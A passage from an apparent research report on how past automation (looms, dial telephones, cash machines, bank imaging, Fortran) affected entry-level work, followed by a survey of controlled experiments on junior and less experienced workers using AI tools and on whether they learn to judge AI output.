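Bessen used the payroll records of a mill in Lowell, Massachusetts, to see how weavers learned. In 1842, during a slump, the Lowell mills gave each weaver a third loom. Even experienced weavers couldn't keep up, so the mills slowed the looms by about 15% and took roughly a year and a half to return them to full speed. Between 1835 and 1855, the number of looms per weaver at this mill rose from 1.8 to 3.4, and each weaver's hourly output rose by about 80%. The mill used the same looms throughout. Once Bessen allowed for learning, improved equipment explained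 a gain of 7% at most. Over the whole century, he attributes a third to a half of the technical progress in weaving to what weavers learned on the job.

That learning was expensive. Training a beginner on two looms cost the mill about 2,800 yards of lost cloth, and training her on three cost about 10,500. In Bessen's model of the owner's decision, the most profitable number of looms per weaver rises with

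w × T / p

where w is the wage, T is how long a weaver stays and p is the value of the cloth. A higher wage makes it worth getting more out of each weaver. A longer stay gives the mill more time to recover the cost of training, and cheaper cloth means it loses less while she learns. By 1842, cloth prices had fallen relative to wages and weavers were staying longer, so a third loom paid off where it wouldn't have before. An employer deciding whether to teach a junior to run several agents faces a similar calculation, and it looks worse if juniors change firms every two years.

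The people who got these jobs changed too. Before 1842, Lowell's weavers were mostly literate farm girls who stayed only briefly. Bessen (2003) found in *Technology and Learning by Factory Workers* that the mills then increasingly hired local residents, including Irish immigrants and people who couldn't read. Literate workers learned faster, but local workers stayed longer, which came to matter more.

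Weavers in 1836 earned some of the highest pay open to women, according to Invention & Technology, a history magazine. But their pay rose much more slowly than their output. After giving each weaver a third loom, the mill cut the rate per yard by 28%, so a weaver working at full speed made 50% more cloth but earned about 8% more. Hourly pay in 1855 was less than 10% above its 1835 level.

Bessen (2015) reports that factory weaving jobs increased over the nineteenth century despite automation, because cheaper cloth sold in far larger quantities. Hourly output rose 25-fold, so sales had to grow as much just to keep total working hours steady. Weavers' wages rose sharply relative to other workers' only late in the century. Bessen says factory wages stayed flat for decades until employers standardized skills and training, which let a worker take her experience to another mill.

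### The handloom weavers of Britain

Bessen's wage and output figures cover mill workers. In Britain, most of the weavers who competed with power looms worked at home, and they fared much worse. Earlier automation had expanded their trade. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) describes how spinning machines cut the labor needed to spin 100 pounds of cotton from over 50,000 hours in the early 1700s to about 300 by 1795. The cheap yarn increased demand for weavers. Handloom weaving was easy to learn and took little money to start, so many people took it up, including former spinners. The number of handloom weavers rose from about 108,000 in 1788 to 240,000 in 1820, and for the first part of that period they lived well.

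After power looms arrived, average weekly earnings for handloom weavers fell from 240 old pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820, a loss of more than half after inflation. Few weavers could move to power-loom factories, which employed only about 11,000 people in 1820. Cotton factory workers earned about 124 pence a week that year, roughly half of what a handloom weaver had made in 1806. Some weavers also disliked factory discipline, but Acemoglu and Johnson think the bigger problem was a lack of other work. Wages across the British economy probably didn't start to rise until the 1830s, when a weaver who had been thirty in 1806 would have been in his mid-fifties or older.

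The economist David Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that machinery "did not lessen the demand for labor." He retracted that view two years later, and Acemoglu and Johnson suspect the weavers' decline changed his mind.

Britain still had about 240,000 handloom weavers in 1831, but they were working longer hours for a fraction of their former pay. A steady number of entry-level jobs is therefore weak evidence that beginners are doing well, unless pay holds up too.

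### Telephone operators

In 1920, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for young American women. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) estimate in *Answering the Call of Automation* that about 14% of white, American-born women born around 1900 were operators at some point. Operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. AT&T, which ran most of the US network, looked for high school graduates of about eighteen who lived at home, had good hearing and could do sums quickly. It hired no Black operators until after 1940. The job paid better than factory work, but as many as 40% of operators left each year.

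Dial telephones let callers make local connections themselves. Feigenbaum and Gross studied 2,845 cities of up to 100,000 people, of which 261 switched to dial service by 1940. They compared young women in cities that switched, before and after the change, with young women in cities that had not yet switched. The number of operators aged 16 to 25 fell by 50–80% right after a switch and never recovered.

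Because most women changed their names when they married, Feigenbaum and Gross used genealogists' family trees to link census records and follow the operators who lost their jobs. Ten years later, operators from cities that had switched were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators than those from other cities. Operators over 25 at the start were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Those who did work were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation.

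Young women who came of age after the switch did better. They were about as likely to work as young women had been before it, many as typists and secretaries for similar pay and others in restaurants for less. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross take this as a sign that employers found new uses for young women who would otherwise have become operators. They also found no evidence that wages fell, though the wage data are limited.

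This study is the best historical evidence that beginners can find other first jobs, but its estimate is imprecise. The switch removed operator jobs equal to 0.66% of all young women in these cities. The estimated change in the share of young women working was +0.03 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.43, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.8 to +0.9. That range includes −0.66, so the study can't rule out that every lost operator job meant one fewer young woman at work. Conditions were also favorable, because American offices were hiring women in large numbers throughout this period. New work made up for less of the loss in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression.

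AT&T still needed some operators for long-distance, information and emergency calls. That work was more complex, so it went to better-trained and more experienced women, who tended to be older. AT&T thus kept a reshaped version of the job but gave much less of it to beginners. Someone who looked only at the remaining operators' tasks would have seen a more skilled occupation and missed the decline in entry-level work.

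AT&T spent two or three years preparing each city's switch to automation. The switch itself took a few minutes, but AT&T didn't finish automating the whole network until 1978. Operators in one city could therefore lose their jobs overnight while the occupation survived elsewhere for decades. Operators had been central to almost everything AT&T did, which Feigenbaum and Gross (2023), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, give as a main reason the company took nearly a century to automate one task.

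### Two floors of one bank

Weavers and operators had little say in how their work changed. *Upstairs, Downstairs* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2002) found that managers had a good deal of say at a large American bank, which it calls Cabot Bank. Customers deposited 2.8 million checks there each day. According to the Boston Fed's *Upstairs, Downstairs* (2002), industry mergers were pressuring Cabot and its competitors to process checks more efficiently. The bank brought in digital imaging, which let staff work from a picture of a check instead of the paper.

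The downstairs department handled ordinary deposits. Before imaging arrived, a single proof machine operator removed the staples from a bundle of checks, typed in each amount, added up the total and compared it with the deposit slip. If the numbers didn't match, she looked for the mistake, which might be her own typing error, the customer's arithmetic error or a lost check. After imaging arrived, managers divided the tasks that computers couldn't do into narrow jobs.

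The upstairs department handled the roughly 3% of checks that needed individual attention, such as overdrafts, stop-payment requests and large checks whose signatures had to match the bank's records. Before imaging, these jobs were narrow. One employee, for instance, verified signatures on checks for more than $2,000. After imaging, managers here combined linked tasks into broader jobs, and Autor and colleagues found that the bank needed more problem-solving skill.

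The same technology narrowed jobs downstairs at the bank and broadened them upstairs. The American Prospect (2003) describes the downstairs approach as an old tradition of narrowly defined tasks, adapted to new equipment. Regulation also limited what managers could change in one of the departments. Autor and colleagues add that competition may eventually push banks toward whichever arrangement is cheapest, so managers may be able to choose how to organize jobs only in the short run.

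For hybrid junior roles, the case shows that the technology alone doesn't determine a beginner's daily work. One firm might have its juniors correct whatever an AI system couldn't read, while another has them handle a client's problem from start to finish. But the study covers only two departments in one bank, and draws on 25 interviews, observation and the bank's records of pay and productivity. It provides good evidence that managers can choose what work juniors do, but much weaker evidence about what most managers will decide.

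### Bank tellers and cash machines

The most famous example of automation that didn't destroy jobs also comes from banking. Banks began installing cash machines in the 1970s and greatly expanded their use from the mid-1990s. According to Bessen, the average urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 but only 13 in 2004. This made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, increasing the number of urban branches by 43%. Tellers spent less time counting cash and more time getting to know customers and selling them services.

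By these figures, new branches made up for most of the lost jobs but not all. If the average branch goes from 20 tellers to 13, the number of branches must grow 54% to keep total employment steady. It grew 43%, which leaves about 7% fewer tellers. National totals look better. The technology trade group CCIA says teller employment grew from around 500,000 in the 1980s to nearly 600,000 in 2010, and Fortune (2026) calls it broadly stable from 1980 to 2010. An article from Brookings, a Washington research institute, counted 472,000 tellers in 2018 and still presented the job as one that had survived automation.

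Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* reports that the number of bank teller jobs has fallen by nearly 30% since 2010, to a little over 340,000. The sources disagree on how many tellers there were at the peak, but agree that the growth ended. The number of bank branches also peaked in 2010, at more than 90,000, and has since dropped by roughly 20,000, according to the Richmond Fed.

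Critics say the familiar story stops too early. They argue that cash machines took over one task inside the branch, while online and mobile banking removed much of the reason to visit one. LSU's *The Case of the Disappearing Bank Branches* (2025) describes research that also attributes the decline in branches to technology, which made customers less loyal to local banks and branches less profitable.

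Bessen argued that cash machines made branches cheaper to run, which led banks to open more of them. That held for about two decades, and the later fall doesn't prove him wrong. But the tellers' new work of advising and selling depended on customers visiting branches. Under the task model, that work would have counted as safe because no machine could do it, yet it disappeared once customers found another way to bank. A junior role built around presenting AI-drafted reports to clients would have the same weakness if clients started asking the AI directly.

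Beginners also seem to have felt the decline first. Job postings for tellers have dropped by almost two-thirds, more than twice as much as teller employment. Some of that gap could come from tellers changing jobs less often. But a bank can shrink its staff by not replacing people who leave, in which case young applicants lose out before any working teller does.

### Coders and human computers

Supporters of the hybrid role took the idea of moving up a level of abstraction from programming, so the history of programming especially matters to their argument. According to the standard story, programming in the 1950s was split between programmers, who planned a program as a flowchart, and low-status coders, who translated the chart into numeric instructions. Assemblers and then Fortran, a high-level language that IBM released in 1957, automated the translation. If the coders then became programmers,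 they would be a very close precedent for today's juniors.

*The Myth of the Coder*, published in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, found almost no evidence that the coder's job was separate from the programmer's. Trade magazines of the 1950s rarely mention human coders. A 1960 salary survey lists several grades of programmer, all of whom both drew flowcharts and wrote the instructions. Some accounts describe coding as the most routine and worst-paid part of programming, and say the job title faded in the 1960s as software took over the work. But the loss of the title doesn't show that coders moved into higher-level jobs.

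If the same person did both tasks, Fortran changed an existing job rather than moving junior workers into a higher one. That supports the claim that people move to higher-level tasks when software takes over the routine ones, but it is weak evidence about whether employers keep beginners whose work was mostly routine. The programming profession grew enormously afterward, but it was a young field, and almost all its customers were buying software for the first time.

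Human computers are a better example of people changing jobs. Before electronic machines, a "computer" was someone employed to do long calculations by hand, and many were women. Some of these women became the first programmers of ENIAC, an early general-purpose electronic computer. *When Computer Coding Was a 'Woman's' Job* (Little, 2017) describes their work as underpaid and undervalued. Moving to more abstract work didn't bring them better pay or status.

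Dorothy Vaughan is the best-known case. She ran a unit of human computers at the Langley laboratory of NACA, the agency that became NASA, from 1949 to 1958. *God is real unless declared integer* (2026), a blog post on the history of Fortran, recounts how she taught herself the language at forty-eight because electronic machines were about to take over her unit's work. She was an experienced mathematician and manager who already knew what a correct answer looked like, which made it easier to learn a new way of getting one. Her career is better evidence about senior workers who adapt than about people looking for a first job.

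### From handling materials to reading screens

Shoshana Zuboff studied what this kind of change demands of people in *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988). She spent several years in offices and factories that had recently moved to computer control, including paper mills. Operators there had learned to judge pulp by its look, feel and smell. After the change, they had to judge it from a control room, using numbers on a screen.

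Zuboff called the old way of working "action-centered" and the new one "intellective." According to the Los Angeles Times review (1988), action-centered work relies on physical cues and on what people tell each other, while intellective work means turning raw data into something useful. Even an operator who was good at the old job may have to learn to picture what is happening inside a vat she can't see, decide whether a strange reading means a bad batch or a faulty sensor, and predict how a change at one stage will affect the next.

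Access to information also made a difference. At one mill, production workers could see the same cost and price data as their managers, and they used it to make profitable changes to the process. Zuboff predicted that efficiency would eventually lead most companies to involve workers in solving problems, so the line between managers and operators would fade. But the narrow jobs downstairs at Cabot Bank suggest that not every company saw the same advantage. In *What Have we Learned from the Smart Machine?*, Burton-Jones calls Zuboff's book one of the most celebrated works in information systems research and suggests that researchers could still learn more from it.

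Zuboff's operators had worked with the pulp for years before they saw it as numbers, so they could connect a reading to something they remembered. A junior analyst in a hybrid role who works from an AI agent's finished charts lacks that advantage. The analyst has to start with intellective work and somehow acquire the experience needed to make sense of it.

### What the cases have in common

In nearly all these cases, people ended up doing more supervising and problem-solving and less routine work. This history is fairly good evidence that tasks shift upward. The main exception is the downstairs floor at Cabot Bank.

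The number of jobs, however, changed differently in each case. Factory weaving jobs multiplied, telephone operator jobs for young women mostly vanished, and bank teller jobs held steady for about thirty years and then fell. Demand explains much of the difference. People bought far more cloth when it got cheaper, but dial telephones did little to raise productivity, so they created hardly any extra work for operators. Strong demand protected teller jobs only while customers used branches.

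The new jobs often went to different people from those who had lost the old ones. Few handloom weavers found work at power looms, and the secretarial jobs that appeared after dial telephones went mostly to younger women rather than former operators. Later cohorts of young women did better than the operators because newcomers have no old skill to lose and can train for whatever work is growing. Graduates have the same advantage, but it helps them only if employers are hiring newcomers.

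Learning the new work took months or years and cost employers money, so the Lowell mills paid for training only when prices and job tenure made it worthwhile. Bessen sees the same problem in graphic design, where the internet and then smartphones kept changing the skills employers wanted. Schools went on teaching print design, and employers hesitated to train people who might leave. The top tenth of designers taught themselves and now earn high pay, while the typical designer's pay has hardly changed in thirty years.

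### Famous cases and convenient dates

Writers choose historical examples that are surprising or well documented, which distorts the picture of how automation affected entry-level jobs. Cash machines became a famous example because people expected tellers to disappear and they didn't. Entry-level jobs that shrank as expected are less interesting to write about. Dorothy Vaughan is portrayed in a Hollywood film, but human computers who left work when the machines arrived are much harder to trace.

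The start and end dates matter just as much, and Bessen and his critics can both be right about the same occupation if their data end in different years. The automation of weaving looks like a disaster in 1820 but a success by 1890, and bank tellers' jobs looked safe in 2010 but look endangered today.

A fairer test would list every entry-level job that a new machine could affect and then follow them all, including the ones now forgotten. Feigenbaum and Gross come closest for a single occupation, because their study includes both cities that switched to dial and cities that didn't. Autor and Thompson's broader study of 303 occupations found that employment grew in some and shrank in others. Neither study supports a general rule that automation creates as many entry-level jobs as it removes.

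### Where the comparison with AI fails

AI affects many more kinds of work at once than the dial telephone did, which is why Amodei doubts that graduates can simply switch fields. A young woman who couldn't become an operator in 1930 could learn to type, because the dial telephone had no effect on typing. Feigenbaum and Gross accept that dial telephones directly affected a small share of jobs compared with AI. But they also point out that the dial system did nothing except replace operators, and did so more abruptly than most technologies do today, yet local economies still adjusted fairly quickly.

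AI has also improved much faster than earlier machines spread. Dial service took about sixty years to reach AT&T's whole network, and power looms took decades to displace handlooms. At the leading AI companies, by Amodei's account, AI took over most of the coding within four years. Other firms may adopt AI more slowly because, like AT&T, they have to reorganize everything connected to the task. But a college student choosing a major has less time to see which jobs will last.

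The biggest difference is that AI can take over some of the supervising. Autor and colleagues argued in 2002 that computers could do only what programmers could spell out as if-then rules. When something happened that the programmer hadn't foreseen, a person had to step in. That limit protected the problem-solving jobs upstairs at Cabot Bank. Today's AI models learn from examples and can attempt tasks that nobody knows how to write down as rules, including some of the checking that juniors are supposed to keep in the hybrid role.

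Looms slowly took over some of the weaver's supervising too. The weft fork stopped a loom when the cross thread broke, so the weaver didn't have to catch it. A British patent covered it in 1834, but American mills were still adopting it in the 1870s. The Northrop loom began replacing empty bobbins automatically only at the end of the century. Each step took a separate invention, and mills had years between steps to profit from the weavers they had trained.

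In Bessen's formula, T is the time a weaver stays, but the employer's main concern is how long her new skill remains useful. If a junior needs a year to learn to check an agent's work and a better model takes over the checking a year later, the employer has one year to recover the cost of the training. The Lowell mills had decades before a machine could do what they had taught their weavers.

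## Controlled experiments on less experienced workers using AI

The claim that juniors can do the harder work is the easiest to test of the four claims about hybrid junior roles. Researchers randomly give some people AI, set everyone the same work and compare the results. In many of these trials, the least skilled or least experienced people gained the most. But most of the tools were chatbots or autocomplete programs from 2022 to 2024, and people rarely attempted work above their level.

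### Writing and consulting

Noy and Zhang ran one of the first trials, reported in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. They gave 453 college-educated professionals writing tasks typical of their occupations and let a random half use ChatGPT. That half took 40% less time on average and produced better work. Weaker writers gained most, which narrowed the gap with stronger ones. ChatGPT users also spent less of their time on rough drafts and more on ideas and editing, much as supporters of the hybrid role predict. But Noy and Zhang found that ChatGPT mostly replaced effort instead of adding to people's skill.

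Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, tested how GPT-4, then the most capable model available, affected the work of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. About half worked through 18 tasks in designing and launching a new shoe, such as dividing up the market and drafting a press release. Everyone first did a similar exercise without AI. For the main tasks, a third worked without AI, a third got GPT-4, and a third got GPT-4 and a short course on prompting. Graders who didn't know which consultants had used AI scored the answers out of 10. The average was 4.4 without AI, 5.7 with GPT-4, and 5.9 with GPT-4 and the course. Consultants with AI also worked faster and finished more of the tasks.

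Among consultants with AI, those who scored in the bottom half on the first exercise improved more than those in the top half. The 2026 version of *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* suggests that AI may therefore be an equalizer. But people who do badly on one exercise tend to do better on the next with or without help, which weakens this evidence. Scores should also have moved closer together if AI had evened out the consultants overall, but they spread out slightly, from a standard deviation of 0.45 points without AI to 0.61 with GPT-4 and 0.52 with GPT-4 and the course. AI may have reduced existing differences in skill while creating new differences in how well people used it.

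The other half of the consultants got a business case that Dell'Acqua and colleagues had designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. They had to tell a chief executive which of the company's brands had the most potential to grow. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interview notes changed what the numbers meant. Without AI, 84% of consultants got the right answer, compared with 71% with GPT-4 and 60% with GPT-4 and the course. Graders who didn't know the right answer found the AI-assisted recommendations more coherent and persuasive, even when they were wrong. That makes a junior's work harder to review, since a senior would look more closely at a muddled memo.

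Newer consultants did about as well as longer-serving ones on the shoe tasks, but on the brand case they were about 12 percentage points less likely to answer correctly. This figure covers consultants with and without AI, so it doesn't show that AI misled newer staff more often. Still, experience mattered on the task that AI got wrong, and a hybrid role leaves that sort of task to the junior. But the case was only one task, and today's models might well solve it.

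### A coding assistant at three companies

Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, studied developers doing their ordinary jobs. They analyzed three trials that companies had run with GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested code as a developer typed:

- Microsoft gave access to about half of 1,746 developers, mostly in the United States, from September 2022 to April 2023.
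- Accenture gave access to 61% of 320 developers in Southeast Asia from July to December 2023.
- An unnamed electronics manufacturer gave it to all 3,054 of its developers in the fall of 2023, but in random order.

Cui and colleagues found that developers who used Copilot completed 26% more pull requests a week, which are packages of code submitted for review. The standard error is 10 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be from about 6% to 46%.

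Only Microsoft's data include tenure and job level. Developers with less than the median time at the company were more likely to try Copilot (82% against 72%) and to keep using it. Their pull requests rose by 39%, compared with 13% for longer-serving developers. By job level, pull requests rose by 40% for juniors and 7% for seniors. In *How generative AI affects highly skilled workers*, Walsh reported gains of 27–39% for newer and junior staff and 8–13% for senior staff across several measures of output.

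The difference in uptake is statistically significant, but the differences in output gains are not. If Copilot had helped newer and longer-serving developers equally, a gap in pull requests as big as the one at Microsoft would still appear by chance about one time in five. The gap is statistically significant when the comparison includes everyone Microsoft offered Copilot to, whether or not they used it, but that comparison doesn't distinguish between larger gains among users and higher uptake. The median tenure was between two and four years, so many "short-tenure" developers were past the entry-level stage, and some may have been experienced developers who had recently changed employers.

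Experienced people can also lose time with AI. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) compares the company trials with one in which 16 experienced developers worked on open-source projects they knew well. With AI tools from early 2025, they took 19% longer, although they had expected to be 20–24% faster. They already knew the code, so AI could help them less than it would help a newcomer. The trial was small and included no novices. Its tools are also nearly two years old now, so the result is weak evidence of how fast the same developers would be today.

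### Consultants doing data science

In all these trials, people did work from their own jobs. In *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues instead asked BCG consultants to do data scientists' work, so their experiment is the closest test of whether AI lets people work above their level. In March and April 2024, they randomly assigned consultants either to use ChatGPT with GPT-4 or to rely on websites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. Both groups received training first. More than 60% of the consultants had never written code or knew only the basics.

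Each consultant attempted two of three tasks, with 90 minutes for each:

- **Coding:** write a program in the Python language to clean and combine two sets of sales data.
- **Statistics:** find mistakes in an analysis that AI might produce and interpret its results.
- **Prediction:** build a model that forecasts soccer results and judge whether it is reliable enough to invest on.

BCG data scientists helped design the tasks so that ChatGPT would get them wrong without human help. Another 44 data scientists completed them without AI to set a benchmark. The table shows how many percentage points the consultants fell short of that benchmark.

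| Task | All consultants, without ChatGPT | All consultants, with ChatGPT | Competent coders, without ChatGPT | Competent coders, with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 63 | 14 | 56 | 5 |
| Statistics | 32 | 12 | 21 | 5 |
| Prediction | 43 | 26 | 47 | 20 |

BCG reports that consultants who had never written code reached 29% of the data scientists' benchmark on the coding task without ChatGPT and 84% with it. Competent coders went from 44% to 95%. Both groups gained more than 50 points, but the gap between them narrowed only from 15 points to 11. On the prediction task, where ChatGPT was least reliable, competent coders gained 27 points, compared with 17 for the average consultant. BCG suggests that people who learn to code also learn to break a problem into parts they can check.

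The trial left out some of what makes senior work hard. A junior in a hybrid role is supposed to specify the work and judge the result, and both were easier for the consultants in the trial. The coding task came with detailed guidelines for cleaning the data, so they didn't have to decide what needed doing. Most had also cleaned data before with tools such as Excel, so they knew what a correct result should look like. The consultants were also compared with data scientists who had no AI, whereas an employer choosing between a beginner and a data scientist would give AI to either one.

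The consultants seem to have learned almost nothing about data science. Afterward, everyone answered five technical questions without ChatGPT, and those who had used it earlier did no better than those who hadn't. Even doing the coding task didn't improve people's answers. Wiles and colleagues compare ChatGPT to an exoskeleton, which makes people stronger only while they wear it. Consultants who had used ChatGPT also became more overconfident about it. When rating its chances of solving problems that were beyond it, they gave estimates 5–10 percentage points higher than the other consultants did.

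The consultants had only ninety minutes to learn a new skill and didn't know they would be tested. But *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of later research, also concludes that performing well with AI is not the same as retaining the skill.

### Specialists and outsiders with the same AI

Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Wall Effect*, compared specialists with outsiders when both had AI. In 2024, 78 employees of IG, a British trading firm, planned and wrote investing articles for its website. Twelve were web analysts who did this as part of their job, 26 were marketing specialists who did related work, and 40 were software developers, data scientists and other technology staff. Some participants had AI and others did not.

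With AI, web analysts, marketing specialists and technology staff planned articles about equally well, averaging between 4.05 and 4.18 out of 5. The web analysts scored 3.96 for their writing and the marketing specialists 3.92, but the technology staff scored only 3.42, according to Rand's (2026) Harvard Business School article, *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*. AI cut the average time to write an article from 87 minutes to 22.

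Candelon and Bojinov (2026) report in *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'* that the technology staff often made the AI's drafts worse by editing articles as if they were technical documentation. The staff removed phrases that sounded like marketing, made articles too short to rank well in search engines and deleted lines inviting readers to act. One data scientist admitted that he had "added random stuff to make it more 'marketing.'"

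The trial included only twelve web analysts, so it could easily miss a moderate difference between them and the marketing specialists. It also tested people with experience in other fields, not beginners. New graduates have usually studied their field but never worked in it, so it's hard to say which group they resemble. Candelon and Bojinov argue that AI makes broad foundational knowledge more valuable than repeated practice, which would favor graduates. But they also say that turning a plan into a good article takes many small judgments that depend on tacit knowledge from experience, which graduates don't have yet.

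Skill with AI also matters. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026), people standing in for early-career workers taught themselves a technical subject, some with AI and some with ordinary materials. The ability to get useful answers from AI, filter them and check them predicted who gained most from using it, while grades and prior knowledge did not. People who lacked this ability gained little, and some did worse than they would have without AI. Giving participants a diagram of the main concepts made results more even, so an employer might be able to help weaker users with a standard procedure.

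Another randomized experiment, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), used formal education as its measure of skill and found that AI increased productivity more for people with less education.

### When AI does the whole task

In most of these trials, people worked back and forth with an assistant, whereas a junior in a hybrid role would often give an agent the whole task and see only the result. Ide and Talamàs's model predicts that moving from assistants to agents favors the most knowledgeable workers, but the experimental evidence on this prediction is mostly indirect.

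*Harnessing Abundance* (2026) describes a trial in which Chen and Chan had experts and non-experts write advertisements, then measured how many people clicked on them. Some participants wrote without AI, some had a chatbot write a draft, and some wrote their own copy and asked the chatbot for feedback. Experts who started from the chatbot's draft did worse than experts without AI, because the draft steered them toward generic ideas. Non-experts who got feedback caught up with the experts, but they did the writing themselves, and hybrid roles don't usually divide the work that way.

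Who gains most from AI also depends on the task. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) concludes that less skilled people gain most on well-defined tasks, while skilled people tend to gain more as tasks become complex and open-ended. Two trials cited in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* fit this pattern. On law school exams, where the questions are well defined, AI helped the weakest students enormously, while the strongest did worse with it. Among small-business owners in Kenya, who had to decide which advice suited their business, AI advice helped strong performers, but weak performers tended to do worse when they followed it.

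In *Code with Me or for Me?*, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) ran what they call the first controlled study of how developers work with agents. They recruited regular users of coding assistants and compared an assistant with an agent. The agent reduced the effort that tasks took and helped complete some that users might not have managed otherwise, but it was harder to make sure that users understood what it was doing. The study mainly compared the two tools, not novices with experts. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (January 2026) reported that evidence was still lacking on how developers with different levels of experience work with agents in practice.

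*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) draws on 13 observations and a survey of 99 people, all with at least three years of professional experience. The developers planned the work, supervised AI agents closely and gave them only a few tasks at a time. They kept agents away from complex tasks and core business logic. Beginners would find this approach hard to copy because they may not yet know which parts of a program are core.

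There is therefore decent evidence that novices gain more than experienced workers from AI assistants on well-defined tasks. This advantage probably shrinks when an agent does the whole task, because the person then contributes mainly instructions and judgment, where experience counts most, though this is an inference from older tools. An agent that needs little checking could also let novices match experts, but employers might then see little need for either.

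### From test scores to jobs

A trial can show how well people do a set task with AI, but not whether an employer would hire them, which tasks their job would include or whether they would later be promoted. Even the company trials measured only the output of existing employees over a few months. Accenture abandoned a second Copilot trial after a large layoff affected 42% of the participants. Cui and colleagues don't attribute the layoff to AI, but productivity estimates from such a trial couldn't have predicted it.

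Gains on set tasks may also overstate gains at work. In a laboratory experiment, developers with an AI assistant finished one small programming task 56% faster, while output in the company trials rose 26%. These figures measure different things, but *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity* (Coupé and Wu, 2025) finds some sign of the same pattern across many studies. It estimates an average gain of 17%, with larger effects in experiments than in studies that compare users and non-users without random assignment.

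Even a large productivity gain for juniors could either raise or lower demand for them. Suppose a junior costs $1,000 a week and writes five reports, while a senior costs $2,500 and writes twelve. A report costs $200 from the junior and about $208 from the senior. If AI raises the junior's output by 40% and the senior's by 10%, the costs fall to about $143 and $189. The employer then has a reason to give juniors more of the work, but needs only ten of them instead of fourteen to write 70 reports a week. Whether the firm hires or cuts juniors depends on how much work it can shift from seniors and how many more reports its clients will buy.

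This example assumes that the employer still needs the junior, which most trials can't establish because they don't test AI by itself. Suppose juniors score 40 out of 100 alone and 80 with AI. If AI scores 50 by itself, the junior adds 30 points to what the employer could get from AI alone. If AI scores 78, the junior adds only two, which the employer may decide isn't worth a salary. A trial that compares only juniors with and without AI would show the same 40-point gain in both cases.

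*AI and jobs* suggests that large gains for less skilled workers on simple tasks may mean that AI can replace them, because models already do those tasks well enough for employers to automate them. Noy and Zhang's finding that ChatGPT mostly replaced effort is consistent with this. Wiles and colleagues' results are more encouraging for juniors because ChatGPT couldn't do the tasks in their study alone. But they tested GPT-4 in early 2024, and a current agent might do all three tasks without a consultant.

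## Studies of whether juniors learn to judge work that AI does for them

Even where AI agents can do a junior's tasks alone, someone has to notice when the results are bad. In a hybrid role that person is often a beginner, and one objection is that beginners no longer do the work that used to teach people what to look for.

### Control rooms in 1983

The classic version of this argument concerns industrial plants. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that engineers automated whatever they could and left the rest to operators, which in practice meant watching the automatic controls and taking over when something went wrong.

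Bainbridge thought this arrangement would weaken the skills it relied on. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level in a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots in both directions. An operator who has only watched the controls for a long time may be a beginner again, yet has to take over when the process is behaving strangely and needs more skill than usual. Operators also learn how a process behaves by adjusting it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace this, because people taught theory without practice don't understand or remember much of it.

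Bainbridge also worried about the next generation of operators. Like Zuboff's paper-mill operators, the first people to supervise automated plants had once run them by hand. Bainbridge wrote that the plants were "riding on their skills" and that later operators could not be expected to have those skills. Today's senior engineers are in the position of that first generation, and juniors in hybrid roles would be the second.

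Watching is also hard to sustain. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even motivated people couldn't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if little happened on it. Making operators keep a log didn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Something similar seems to happen with AI. Osmani's *Earning taste and judgment* (2026) cites an experiment by Shaw and Nave in which 1,372 people accepted wrong AI answers nearly 80% of the time. They were less accurate but more confident than people without AI.

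Part of Bainbridge's argument doesn't apply to office work. A plant operator may have only minutes to react, whereas a programmer can reread an agent's code for as long as she likes and run tests on it. But one of Bainbridge's less familiar points may apply even more strongly to AI. Operators who deal with frequent alarms get regular practice, so the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training. By that reasoning, a junior learns more from an agent that makes visible mistakes every day than from one that makes a subtle mistake once a month, and she gets less practice at catching mistakes as agents improve.

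### Learning a library with and without AI

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether programmers learn less from a task when AI helps them. Shen and Tamkin did the research through Anthropic, which sells coding tools and so had little to gain from finding that programmers learn less with AI.

The researchers recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs. One was a timer that printed every second while other functions ran, and the other retrieved records and handled missing ones. Everyone got brief instructions and could search the web. Half, chosen at random, also had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could write the complete solution if asked. Afterward, everyone took a 14-question quiz without AI, in which they had to find errors, read code and explain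 how Trio works.

According to Anthropic, the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. People with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second program, while everyone with AI finished it.

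The gap was widest on debugging questions, which are closest to the daily work of a junior in a hybrid role. Shen and Tamkin think people without AI did better because they hit more errors, typically three compared with one for people with AI. Some of these errors appear only when a programmer has misunderstood how Trio runs its operations, so fixing them taught people what they were later quizzed on.

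How people used the assistant mattered a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 people who had AI into six groups.

| What people did | Number of people | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
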